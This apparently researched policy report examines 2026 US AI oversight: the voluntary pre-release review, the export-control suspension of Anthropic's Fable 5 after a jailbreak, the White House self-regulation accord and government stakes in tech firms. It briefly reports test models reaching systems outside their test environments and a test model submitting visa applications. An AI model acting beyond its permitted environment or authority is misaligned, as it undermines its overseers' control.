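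The Treasury, the NSA and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA had 60 days, until 1 August, to design the review. They had to consult several other offices, including NIST, the standards institute that houses CAISI. Under the review, a developer can:

- ask whether a model it is developing counts as covered;
- give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners;
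- work with officials to choose those partners.

The order counts the 30 days back from the release to partners, though news reports often describe them as a review before public release. A developer planning to give partners a model on 1 October could give the government access from 1 September. The order sets no limit on the time between the partner release and a public one, and no deadline for the government to reach a view.

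Government access is subject to requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. Officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate" and are not required to publish them.

The order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing a model, but this clause does not ban such requirements. Another clause preserves every agency's existing legal powers, and a third denies companies any right to enforce the order in court. Commerce could therefore turn to export law ten days later without breaching the order's terms.

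Trump had planned to sign an earlier version of the order on 21 May in front of technology executives but cancelled. He told reporters that he didn't want to do anything that would "get in the way of that lead" over China, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order*. *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) describes the May version as broader and says Trump reportedly cancelled after calls from David Sacks, his former AI czar, and other industry leaders. PBS could not establish how far the two texts differed, but it noted that 30 days was shorter than some in the industry had expected. One guess is that the draft allowed a longer review.

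Senator Bernie Sanders complained that the final order was voluntary and "does almost nothing to protect Americans", according to King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*.

### The restriction of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June Anthropic released two products built on the same model. Mythos 5 had few safeguards and was meant only for selected Glasswing partners. Fable 5 was for everyone and had much stronger safeguards, including classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. Before launch, Anthropic, the US government, the UK's testing institute and private testers together spent thousands of hours attacking those safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

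Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a "jailbreak", a way around the safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. They referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he told Bessent the same day. At least five other companies contacted officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

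On Friday 12 June officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 5:21 p.m. the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required it to get a licence before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had disabled both models for everyone.

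Anthropic complied but objected publicly that evening. It argued that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that applying the same standard across the industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in statute.

The two sides still disagree about much of what happened. The officials' account comes from Sacks's posts, reported in Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), and from unnamed officials, some of them quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Anthropic's account comes from its own statements and from unnamed people close to it. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign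 military intelligence* (2026) carries a Reuters report in which one of these people said the government had approved the launch.

| Disputed point | Officials | Anthropic and people close to it |
|---|---|---|
| Before the launch | Anthropic later fell short of expectations set beforehand | The government knew the date, tested the model and did not object |
| The first demand | Fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model; Amodei refused | Take both models down within 90 minutes, with no details of the threat |
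| The jailbreak | Could make a cyber weapon work | Found a few minor flaws that other public models could also find |
| Anthropic's response | Dismissive, with Amodei reportedly away at a wellness retreat | No retreat, and executives were in touch within 15 minutes |

Anthropic has the better public evidence on how serious the jailbreak was. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that three weaker models, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws when given the same tasks. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to demonstrate an attack on one flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do that too. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but outsiders can repeat them. Anthropic had also shown Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who told Axios that the researchers had asked only what ordinary defenders would ask. More than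 80 security executives and experts signed a letter supporting the company.

Officials may have had other reasons. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported fears that a Chinese organisation had gained access to Mythos, though it could not establish which one or how. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads Commerce's export control bureau, told Congress in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the department's evaluation of the risk, according to S&P Global (2026). He also said no other department had to sign off on the letter. If the NSA already wanted controls, Amazon's report may have been more the trigger than the cause. The government has not published the evaluation, so outsiders cannot tell whether that was the case.

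### Was access to a model an export?

Lutnick sent an "is informed" letter to one company instead of issuing a new rule, as Commerce had done with Nvidia's H20 chip. He cited the Export Control Reform Act's power over emerging technologies, a power that an expert told Reuters the department had never used. He also cited a regulation meant to stop goods from reaching military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that this regulation fits badly with an order covering every foreigner, including British and Japanese users.

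A more basic difficulty is that Fable's users never receive the model. They send a question over the internet and get an answer, while the weights stay on the company's servers. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that Commerce opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 treated remote access to software as outside export control. A bill in Congress would add the power to control remote access, which Lutnick apparently assumed he already had.

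Commerce could reply that a foreign laboratory can reproduce much of a model through distillation. According to Harvard Law Review, that argument would probably fail because the regulations don't count a technology as released merely because someone could extract it. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued on 23 June. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later.

### How access returned

Commerce lifted the restriction in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and to its own foreign staff. He kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June, 18 days after his first letter, he withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

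In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. With the classifier, Fable 5 also refuses harmless coding requests more often and passes them to a weaker model. It is unknown whether the classifier is what satisfied Commerce. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* found no official explanation of what had changed since 12 June.

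CAISI's part in the decision is puzzling. When a member of Congress asked Kessler whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI as the part of Commerce that assesses models. But Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, CAISI's tests of the old safeguards give little support for the restriction. However, Anthropic may have described the researchers' view too favorably, and they may have reached it only after 12 June.

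Besides a classifier, Anthropic promised the government expanded early access to models and safeguards, quick reports of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for government research. It described these commitments as partly a continuation of nearly two years of joint testing. But Lutnick's letter of 26 June had already cited Anthropic's promise to cooperate on "protocols and standards and releases", when the company still needed his permission to sell Fable 5 abroad.

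### Can the review stay voluntary?

A review is voluntary if a developer can decline it without the government retaliating. That is hard to guarantee when the government also buys AI, grants export licences and can prosecute unlicensed exports. Lutnick warned Anthropic of "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if it disobeyed. The NSA, which decides which models are covered, is part of the Department of War, which was fighting Anthropic in court over the supply-chain ban at the time.

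The NSA has a further conflict of interest. It spies by exploiting software flaws, while other organisations want the same models so that they can repair those flaws. Early access to a model could tempt the agency to delay its release until it had finished using the flaws it found. There is no public evidence that the agency has done this, but because the review is secret, there might be none even if it had.

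Kessler made the pressure fairly explicit when he told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they don't follow the order's pathway. Suppose a 30-day delay would cost a developer $100 million and a sudden ban would cost it $1 billion. The developer will accept the delay if it thinks refusing raises the chance of a ban by more than 10 percentage points. After June 2026, many would put the increase higher than that.

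OpenAI's behaviour fits this reasoning. On 26 June it previewed GPT-5.6 to what it called a "small group of trusted partners whose participation has been shared with the government". Bloomberg reported that the government had approved the partners, a stronger claim than OpenAI's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited launch "bad news" and said the company had planned to open access to everyone. The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July.

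Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues from these events that the review is voluntary in name only. The think tank regularly opposes the administration, but some people closer to the events described them similarly. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that the review was "a de-facto licensing regime". Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August and chose not to publish it.

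However, both cases happened within a month of the order, before the agencies had finished designing the review, and officials were plainly improvising. Developers also have their own reasons to accept testing, as OpenAI's quick repair of ChatGPT Agent shows. Anthropic had taken part in a review before the launch, so it was not punished for refusing one.

Another problem with the voluntary system is that developers who submit to the review get no decision they can rely on. Anthropic cooperated and heard no objection, but still lost its product three days later.

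### What a licence would change

A licence is more intrusive than voluntary testing, but it normally comes with rules that bind the government too. The US licensing system for nuclear reactors, for example, uses published safety standards, and a company that is refused a licence can challenge the decision in court.

| | Voluntary review under the June order | The letter of 12 June | A typical statutory licence |
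|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Models above a classified threshold | Two named models | Everyone who meets a published definition |
| Test for approval | None in the order | Commerce's view of the risk | Criteria in a law or regulation |
| Time limit on officials | Up to 30 days of access, but no deadline for a decision | None | Often a deadline or target date |
| Reasons | Shared "as appropriate" | No specific details | Written decision |
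| Appeal | No enforceable rights | Few grounds for going to court | Appeal within the agency, then to a court |

The criteria would be the hardest part to write. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others are drafting a scale for jailbreaks that could supply some of them. It would rate a jailbreak on four things: how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker still has to do, and how easily someone could discover it. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's technique would score close to zero on the first, and officials would have had to explain why they acted anyway. But the drafters sell the models, so they have an interest in a lenient scale.

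Opponents of licensing fear delay most. Danny Jenkins, who runs the security company ThreatLocker, told Fortune that holding back technology would leave the United States behind while criminals ignored the rules. A licence can also protect large firms, because they can handle the paperwork more easily than a new competitor can. In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of seeking regulation for this reason. Eight months later the administration put the company under the strictest control any developer had faced. A formal power to refuse would also outlast the officials who first held it, and a later administration might use it against models whose political answers it disliked. Secret pressure carries the same danger and is harder to challenge in court.

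Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, concludes that Congress has to set the standards and the process if the federal government intends to switch models on and off. Some members are trying to do this. One bill would make large developers publish a safety framework, register with the Commerce Department and pass an independent audit every year (Office of Rep. Trahan, *Frontier Act Section by Section*, 2026). The bill would check a company's practices but would not necessarily require approval for each model. A Senate bill would create an AI Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models (U.S. Congress).

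Approval before release would not have settled the Fable 5 dispute, because Amazon's researchers found the jailbreak after the launch, and thousands of hours of earlier testing had missed it. Any licensing law would therefore need a power to suspend a model already on sale. The Center for American Progress accepts such a power if it is temporary and courts can review it. Under a 14-day limit, for example, Fable 5 would have returned on 26 June unless Commerce had persuaded a court to keep it offline. A judge might well have deferred to Commerce, but the department would have had to show the court its evidence.

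## Can firms regulate themselves under government supervision?

Firms can regulate themselves fairly well when a government agency oversees them and can shut a member down. US nuclear operators have done it since 1979, and stockbrokers since the 1930s. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology firms signed in September 2026, uses some of the same methods, but no such agency oversees it.

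### Nuclear operators

In March 1979 a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and part of a reactor core melted. The same kind of valve had stuck open eighteen months earlier at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant, but the manufacturer had not passed the lesson on to the operators at Three Mile Island. By the end of the year the electricity companies had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to set standards and spread such lessons. Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it.

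About every two years, an INPO team spends around two weeks at each plant. Some of its members are on loan from other operators, so they know the work. The team watches staff in the control room and during repairs, then tells the chief executive what it found. INPO grades the plant from 1 (the best) to 5. It keeps the grades from the public, but chief executives see each other's grades at an annual meeting.

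INPO can't fine anyone or close a plant, so it relies on others to give operators a reason to care about its grades. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal safety regulator, requires operators to insure their plants against damage. The operators' mutual insurer requires INPO membership and charges less for a well-graded plant. The Commission also keeps inspectors at every site and can order a shutdown. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that sells power at $40 per megawatt-hour brings in $960,000 a day, so an idle year costs its owner about $350 million in revenue.

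It took pressure from both the industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to change the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years without much effect. In March 1987 the Commission closed the plant because control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then sent the plant's owner a damning letter about its managers, and within weeks the owner's president had resigned and its chairman had announced his early retirement.

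US reactors produced about 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980 and about 90% by the early 2000s, with far fewer emergency shutdowns. It is hard to say how much of this improvement was due to INPO, because the Commission tightened its own rules after 1979, and the economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram (2012) linked a 10% improvement in operating performance to later deregulation and mergers. INPO has also missed serious problems. Neither it nor the Commission noticed the corrosion at Davis-Besse, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin lining.

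In 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the Commission could withhold INPO reports it had received voluntarily. Secrecy probably makes plant staff more willing to admit mistakes, but it also means outsiders have to take INPO's word for how strict it is.

### Stockbrokers

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that polices about 3,300 US brokerage firms and more than 600,000 brokers. The law requires most firms that sell securities to the public to join. FINRA writes rules, examines its members and can fine, suspend or expel them. In 2021 it fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million and ordered it to pay customers about $13 million.

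The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, inspects FINRA, approves most of its rules and hears appeals against its penalties. A member that loses its appeal to the SEC can go to court. In 2024 an appeals court held that FINRA probably cannot expel a firm before the SEC has reviewed the decision, because a private body needs government supervision to use that much power.

FINRA publishes brokers' disciplinary records, so researchers can test how well its oversight works. Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru (2019) studied the records from 2005 to 2015. About 7% of financial advisers had a record of misconduct. Roughly half lost their jobs after an offence, but 44% of those found another job in the industry within a year. Past offenders were about five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct.

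FINRA's worst failures came from not following up on warnings. A review it commissioned in 2009 found that at least five sources had told its predecessor between 2003 and 2005 that Allen Stanford, a financier, might be running a fraud. The scheme had taken in about $7 billion by the time it collapsed in 2009. The SEC, a government regulator, had suspected Stanford since 1997 and had not stopped him either.

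### What the six firms signed

President Trump signed the accord on 29 September with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. The document is two pages long. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of it, including the four "layers of controls and audits" that each firm promises to set up:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and use, and stop it from hacking or entering systems "in unintended ways".
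2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people.

Recent incidents prompted the hacking language. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed cases in which models under test reached systems outside their test environments.

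The firms also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Trump called the accord "morally binding". AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* reported that the firms were already doing some of these things or had promised to.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord sets up no common, government-appointed auditor and no single testing method, so each firm can hire and pay its own auditor. American accountancy had this problem until 2002, when Congress responded to the collapse of the energy company Enron by creating a public board to inspect the auditors of listed companies. Nobody inspects AI auditors in this way.

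An earlier set of promises suggests where this one may weaken. In July 2023 several AI developers made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House on testing, security and openness, and others joined later. After Trump's election in 2024, FedScoop asked 16 signatories whether they would keep their commitments, and only some said yes (*Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here*). Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. An earlier review by MIT Technology Review had found progress on attacking models to find weaknesses, on cybersecurity and on insider threats, but found that public reporting of what models could do needed more work. Firms seem to have best kept the promises that also protected their own property.

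### The order of the same day

The executive order that Trump signed on 29 September puts no duties on AI developers. It tells federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in most official documents. The full text, printed in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, for now defines the new term the way an existing statute defines "artificial intelligence". The definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals people have set, so it includes email spam filters.

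The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a new legal definition. Congress might later attach duties to that definition. A second order that day set up America.gov, a website for federal services. The National Law Review's *The White House Adopts "Super Intelligence" Terminology and Launches SI-Powered America.gov* (2026) finds that neither order contains a comprehensive regulatory framework.

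### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by four officials that will coordinate federal work on advanced AI. It reports to him and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to CNN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026).

| Leader | Main job | Why it matters here |
|---|---|---|
| Jay Clayton, chair | Director of National Intelligence | Chaired the SEC, which supervises FINRA, in Trump's first term |
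| Andrew Ferguson | Chair of the Federal Trade Commission | His agency enforces consumer-protection and antitrust law |
| Emil Michael | Under Secretary of War | Led the failed contract talks with Anthropic |
| Scott Kupor | Director of the Office of Personnel Management | Former managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI |

The Super Intelligence Force adopted its charter on 15 October, as *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) first reported. That started a 120-day period, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), which ends on 12 February 2027. By then the Force should say what role the federal government ought to play. It has asked the president's science advisers for a report on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biological and other dual-use risks, and control of models. It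 is also reviewing how firms report hacks and other incidents, and what officials could do about them under existing powers, according to *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (STL.News, 2026).

Clayton had already rejected a pause in development on 30 September and said that existing consumer-protection and product-liability laws could deal with harm from AI, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. He compared the task to aviation, where the government promoted both flying and safety. This comparison weakens the case for a purely voluntary system, because American airlines and aircraft need federal certificates to fly.

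The Force's powers are unclear. It has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*), and no budget or staff numbers are publicly known. Its leaders can still use the powers of their other offices. For instance, Ferguson can open an investigation, and Michael has influence over defence contracts. Stan reports that in October the four warned AI companies that they would not tolerate late reports, weak fixes or "a failure to take responsibility", but did not explain what would happen if a company ignored them. The first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

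Michael is also building the system through which developers report breaches and jailbreaks. He is an awkward choice because Anthropic would be reporting its failures to the official who wrote the case for excluding it from defence work, whereas plant staff talk to INPO partly because it can't punish them. Other firms saw what happened to Anthropic and may report as little as they can.

### The December milestones

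The accord set no dates. On 3 December, members of the Force met representatives of the six signatories (SpaceX now owns xAI) and announced some dates, which CNA lists.

| Date | What the firms said they would do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for internal controls, including checks that models don't enter systems in unexpected ways |
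| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have the independent board committee meet to review compliance |

Firms can easily meet these dates because they can hire an auditor and hold a board meeting without changing how they train models. The auditors are due a month before the minimum standards, so at first they may have to judge each firm by its own rules. The standards are also due before the Force finishes its work, so the firms will write them before the government has decided what it wants.

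### How the accord compares

| | INPO | FINRA | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Every reactor operator | Compulsory for most brokerage firms | Six firms, by choice |
| Inspection | Visiting team, about every two years | FINRA's own examiners | An auditor the firm chooses |
| Publication | Grades secret from the public | Disciplinary records public | Not among the four layers |
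| Sanctions | Peer pressure and higher premiums | Fines, suspension, expulsion | None |
| Regulator behind it | Can close a plant | Approves rules and hears appeals | None with statutory powers |

The accord is weakest on sanctions. Officials can hurt a developer, as they did Anthropic with the June export letter and the supply-chain ban, but these powers are not tied to the accord's standards. A firm might therefore ignore its auditor without penalty, or could suddenly lose a product despite passing every audit.

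Nuclear operators also had a stronger reason to help each other than AI developers do. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 history of INPO *Hostages of Each Other*, because the public would blame the whole industry for one plant's accident. AI developers share some of this interest, since a disaster at one could bring harsh laws on all of them. But most electricity companies in 1979 had a local monopoly and lost nothing by helping a distant plant run better. AI developers compete for the same customers, so a rival's embarrassing failure may bring them business.

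The accord could grow into a stronger arrangement. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Clayton may let the industry set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security. The article covers recommendations from the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, so the idea may not be Clayton's own. But Clayton has chaired the SEC, and would know how self-regulatory organisations such as FINRA work and that FINRA's authority comes from an act of Congress.

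### Why rivals can't simply agree to slow down

The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn most agreements between rivals to limit output without asking whether they had benefits, and a joint promise to delay new models could look like one. Criminal penalties run up to $100 million for a company and ten years in prison for a manager. Customers can also sue for three times their losses. If a joint delay cost them $2 billion, they could claim $6 billion and collect all of it from a single firm.

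Safety is a poor defence against an antitrust claim. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the Court refused to weigh the argument because Congress had already chosen competition. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers over an agreement to cooperate on pollution controls, alleging that they had used it to delay the equipment, and the carmakers settled.

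Sharing safety information is less risky, depending on what the firms share. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that exchanging technical details of cyber threats was unlikely to break the law. On that reasoning, sharing a warning about a new jailbreak is probably safe, but sharing a training schedule or a launch date is not, because a rival could use it to judge how hard it needs to compete. Firms will have to avoid exchanging such competitive information at the accord's regular meetings. The president's signature does not protect them, because the Supreme Court held in 1940 that officials' informal approval is no defence to a charge of price-fixing.

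Firms that cooperate can get partial relief from antitrust law. The Justice Department will say in advance whether it intends to challenge a plan, but private plaintiffs can still sue. A 1984 law requires courts to weigh the benefits of a joint research venture, and it limits damages to the actual loss if the members register the venture. Congress later extended the law to joint production and standard-setting.

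The Defense Production Act offers more. It allows "voluntary agreements" between competitors, which take effect as follows:

1. Officials find conditions that may directly threaten national defence or preparations for it.
2. They work out an agreement with the firms, in meetings that a federal employee chairs.
3. The Attorney General consults the chair of the Federal Trade Commission and must find that nothing less harmful to competition would achieve the purpose.
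4. The government publishes the agreement, which can run for up to five years before renewal.

Firms then have a defence against antitrust claims for anything they do within its terms. In August 2020 the federal emergency agency used this power to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic. The provision never expires, so it would remain in force if the Act lapsed on 11 December.

An agreement to share reports of dangerous model behaviour would fit this provision fairly well. A joint slowdown would fit badly because the administration would have to find that slower development helps national defence, and Clayton says that "the risk of not being first is high". An American agreement would also not protect firms from European competition law.

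A developer can slow down alone, though it may lose customers. Rivals can also lobby together for a law that slows all of them, because the Supreme Court has held since 1961 that antitrust law does not apply to joint petitions to the government. Developers who want a slower pace therefore have both legal and commercial reasons to ask Congress for such a law.

### What the firms ask for, and the reply from Congress

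In his 12 September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each developer, coordination between firms on the speed of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step unilaterally, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match that commitment, according to the news agency ANI. A second essay listed five things that AI legislation should include and described steps Anthropic had already taken towards them, according to the newsletter thezvi.

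Unlike an auditor who visits once a year, an embedded evaluator can see a model before the company has decided what to tell the public. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's resident inspectors do a similar job, but they work for the government and have a legal right to enter. An AI developer can end an evaluator's access whenever it likes. thezvi cautiously describes OpenAI's version as "at least some form" of embedded evaluation.

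OpenAI has also suggested a way to measure the pace. It published the perplexity of its base models over time. A base model predicts the next piece of a text, and its perplexity shows how uncertain it was about the pieces that actually came next:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each correct piece. If every p is 1/10, the model's perplexity is 10, as though it were choosing among ten equally likely options. If a better model gives each correct piece a probability of 1/8, its perplexity is 8.

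A pacing rule needs some number like this, and perplexity takes little computing power to calculate. But it depends on the text and on how the model divides words into pieces, so firms would have to agree on both. It also misses much of what matters for safety, because later training can make a model far better at hacking without lowering its perplexity. If rivals shared these figures about their unreleased models, they would face the antitrust problem again.

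On 9 September OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, Reuters reported. Its motives may be mixed, since one national rule could replace a growing number of state laws. But a company that wants to be careful has good reason to want its rivals bound too. The administration has so far preferred voluntary measures. Even in its June review of models before release, it asks for 30 days' access, down from 90 in earlier drafts, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

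Critics in Congress argue that promises must be backed by penalties. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 would have the Department of Energy test advanced AI systems and fine developers at least $1 million a day for releasing one without taking part in the testing. The House bill that would require a yearly independent audit is closer to the accord because it would make the third layer a legal duty. Both bills will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends on 3 January 2027, four weeks before the accord's minimum standards are due.

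## What does the government gain by paying for AI or owning shares in it?

When the US government spends public money on a technology company, it can get a financial return, such as dividends or a profit on shares. It can also get goods or services it needs, such as chips for its weapons or time on a supercomputer, or the right to decide or block what the company does. Recent deals have mostly bought financial returns, goods and services. The government's say over AI developers comes from its legal powers and its contracts, and a small shareholding would add little to it.

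The government now holds stakes in 41 companies, according to a Cato Institute count reported in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. Earlier administrations mostly bought shares during wars or financial crises and with the approval of Congress. Congress did not vote on the current stakes.

### Intel

Intel designs processors and is trying to become a manufacturer for other chip companies. The Biden administration had awarded it up to $7.865 billion under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises American chip factories, but Intel had received only $2.2 billion. On 22 August 2025 it agreed to give the government 433.3 million shares, or 9.9% of the company, in exchange for the unpaid $5.7 billion and another $3.2 billion from Secure Enclave, a programme to make chips for the military. Intel valued the investment at $8.9 billion, or $20.47 a share.

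The government's shares in Intel give it almost no formal control over the company. It has no board seat and no right to inside information, and it must vote with the board on most matters. It also received a warrant (a right to buy shares later at a set price) for another 5% of Intel, which it can use only if Intel's ownership of its manufacturing business falls below 51%.

In return for its stake in Intel, the government gave up some of the conditions on its grants. The original grants paid Intel as it finished buildings and reached production targets. Intel and the Commerce Department dropped those milestones for the $5.7 billion, according to Kasanmascheff, in *How Trump Used Chip Funding to Secure a U.S. Stake in Intel*. The government also gave up its right to reclaim the first $2.2 billion or share in the profits from it.

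The government's return on its Intel stake has been large but unsteady. The stake was worth $61.7 billion at its peak on 30 June 2026 and $27.1 billion on 1 December, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How a thuggish White House and feckless board led Intel to give* (2026). The stake lost about $12 billion on 30 October, after Intel forecast weak sales, according to The Vanguard USA's *Intel stock falls nearly 29%, US stake loses $12 billion*.

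These figures count every share in the deal, but Intel hands over some only as it receives payment for Secure Enclave work. By late September the government had about 299 million shares, for which it had given up roughly $6.2 billion. At the December price they were worth $18.7 billion, still three times as much, though the government won't realize the gain until it sells.

Intel gave up the shares under pressure. On 7 August 2025 Trump had demanded that its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his investments in China. According to board papers that a court later unsealed, a Commerce Department lawyer warned Intel's finance chief against "the mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". The papers also advised directors to consider the benefits of "having a friend in this administration" (Primack, 2026, *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder*).

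Intel shareholder Richard Paisner sued in March 2026 to undo the deal that gave the government its stake in the company. He argues that the directors gave away valuable shares for money Intel had already been awarded, and that the Commerce Department had no authority to demand them. Intel's lawyers reply that the directors negotiated better terms and got the money sooner. Commerce says the CHIPS Act gives it discretion over funding terms. By both sides' accounts, the government had strong influence over Intel before it owned any shares, because it controlled the unpaid grants.

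### Shares with supplies or a veto attached

The Pentagon got more of a service from MP Materials, which runs a rare-earth mine at Mountain Pass, California. Rare earths go into the strong magnets used in missiles, aircraft and electric motors, and China dominates the supply. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to buy $400 million of preferred shares, which together with a warrant could give it about 15% of the company.

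The Pentagon also guaranteed MP Materials at least $110 a kilogram for its main rare-earth product for ten years. If the market price is $60, the Pentagon pays the $50 difference. Once a new magnet factory is running, the Pentagon will take 30% of any amount above $110. It also promised that the factory would have buyers for all its magnets for ten years. This deals with the hold-up problem by shifting to taxpayers the risk that MP Materials builds the factory and then loses its customers to cheaper Chinese magnets.

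When the Japanese company Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel in 2025, the U.S. government took a "golden share" in U.S. Steel, a special share that lets it veto certain decisions, including some plant closures. The R Street Institute notes that the administration has used the share to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. A single share with the right terms can therefore give the state more control than 433 million ordinary shares.

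### A cut of chip sales to China

In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from certain AI chips sold to China, in return for export licences. The government's share was 25% for the H200, which Trump cleared for sale to China that December. Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* describes a January 2026 licensing rule that sends the government part of the proceeds.

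The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so critics argued that the original deal was illegal. The government has since used an import tariff, which it can collect when the chips pass through the United States on their way to China.

The government gains only money from this arrangement. If Chinese customers buy $10 billion of chips, a 25% cut brings in $2.5 billion. The government gets no technology for its own use and no more control over the sales, because Commerce could already refuse a licence. But the cut gives the Treasury a reason to welcome sales that security officials might want to block.

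### The Genesis Mission

Through the Genesis Mission, the government mainly buys a service. Trump created the mission by executive order on 24 November 2025 and put the Department of Energy in charge. The department is to connect AI models with the supercomputers, scientific data and automated experiments at its 17 national laboratories to speed up research in fields such as fusion, materials and nuclear weapons.

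The government supplies the sites, the data and much of the money, and the laboratories' contractors supply the scientists. Technology firms supply chips, models and engineers. In December 2025, 24 organisations signed agreements to take part, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Some firms also contribute money. At Oak Ridge, AMD and its partners agreed to provide two supercomputers and pay part of their cost, while the department houses them and both sides share the computing time.

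The order told the department to write policies on who owns the results. Under existing law, universities and laboratory contractors can usually keep the patents on inventions they make with federal money, and the government gets a free licence for its own use. A firm that does joint research with a laboratory can usually negotiate an exclusive licence in its own field. The developers keep their models. The wartime Army, by contrast, took the patents from its contractors.

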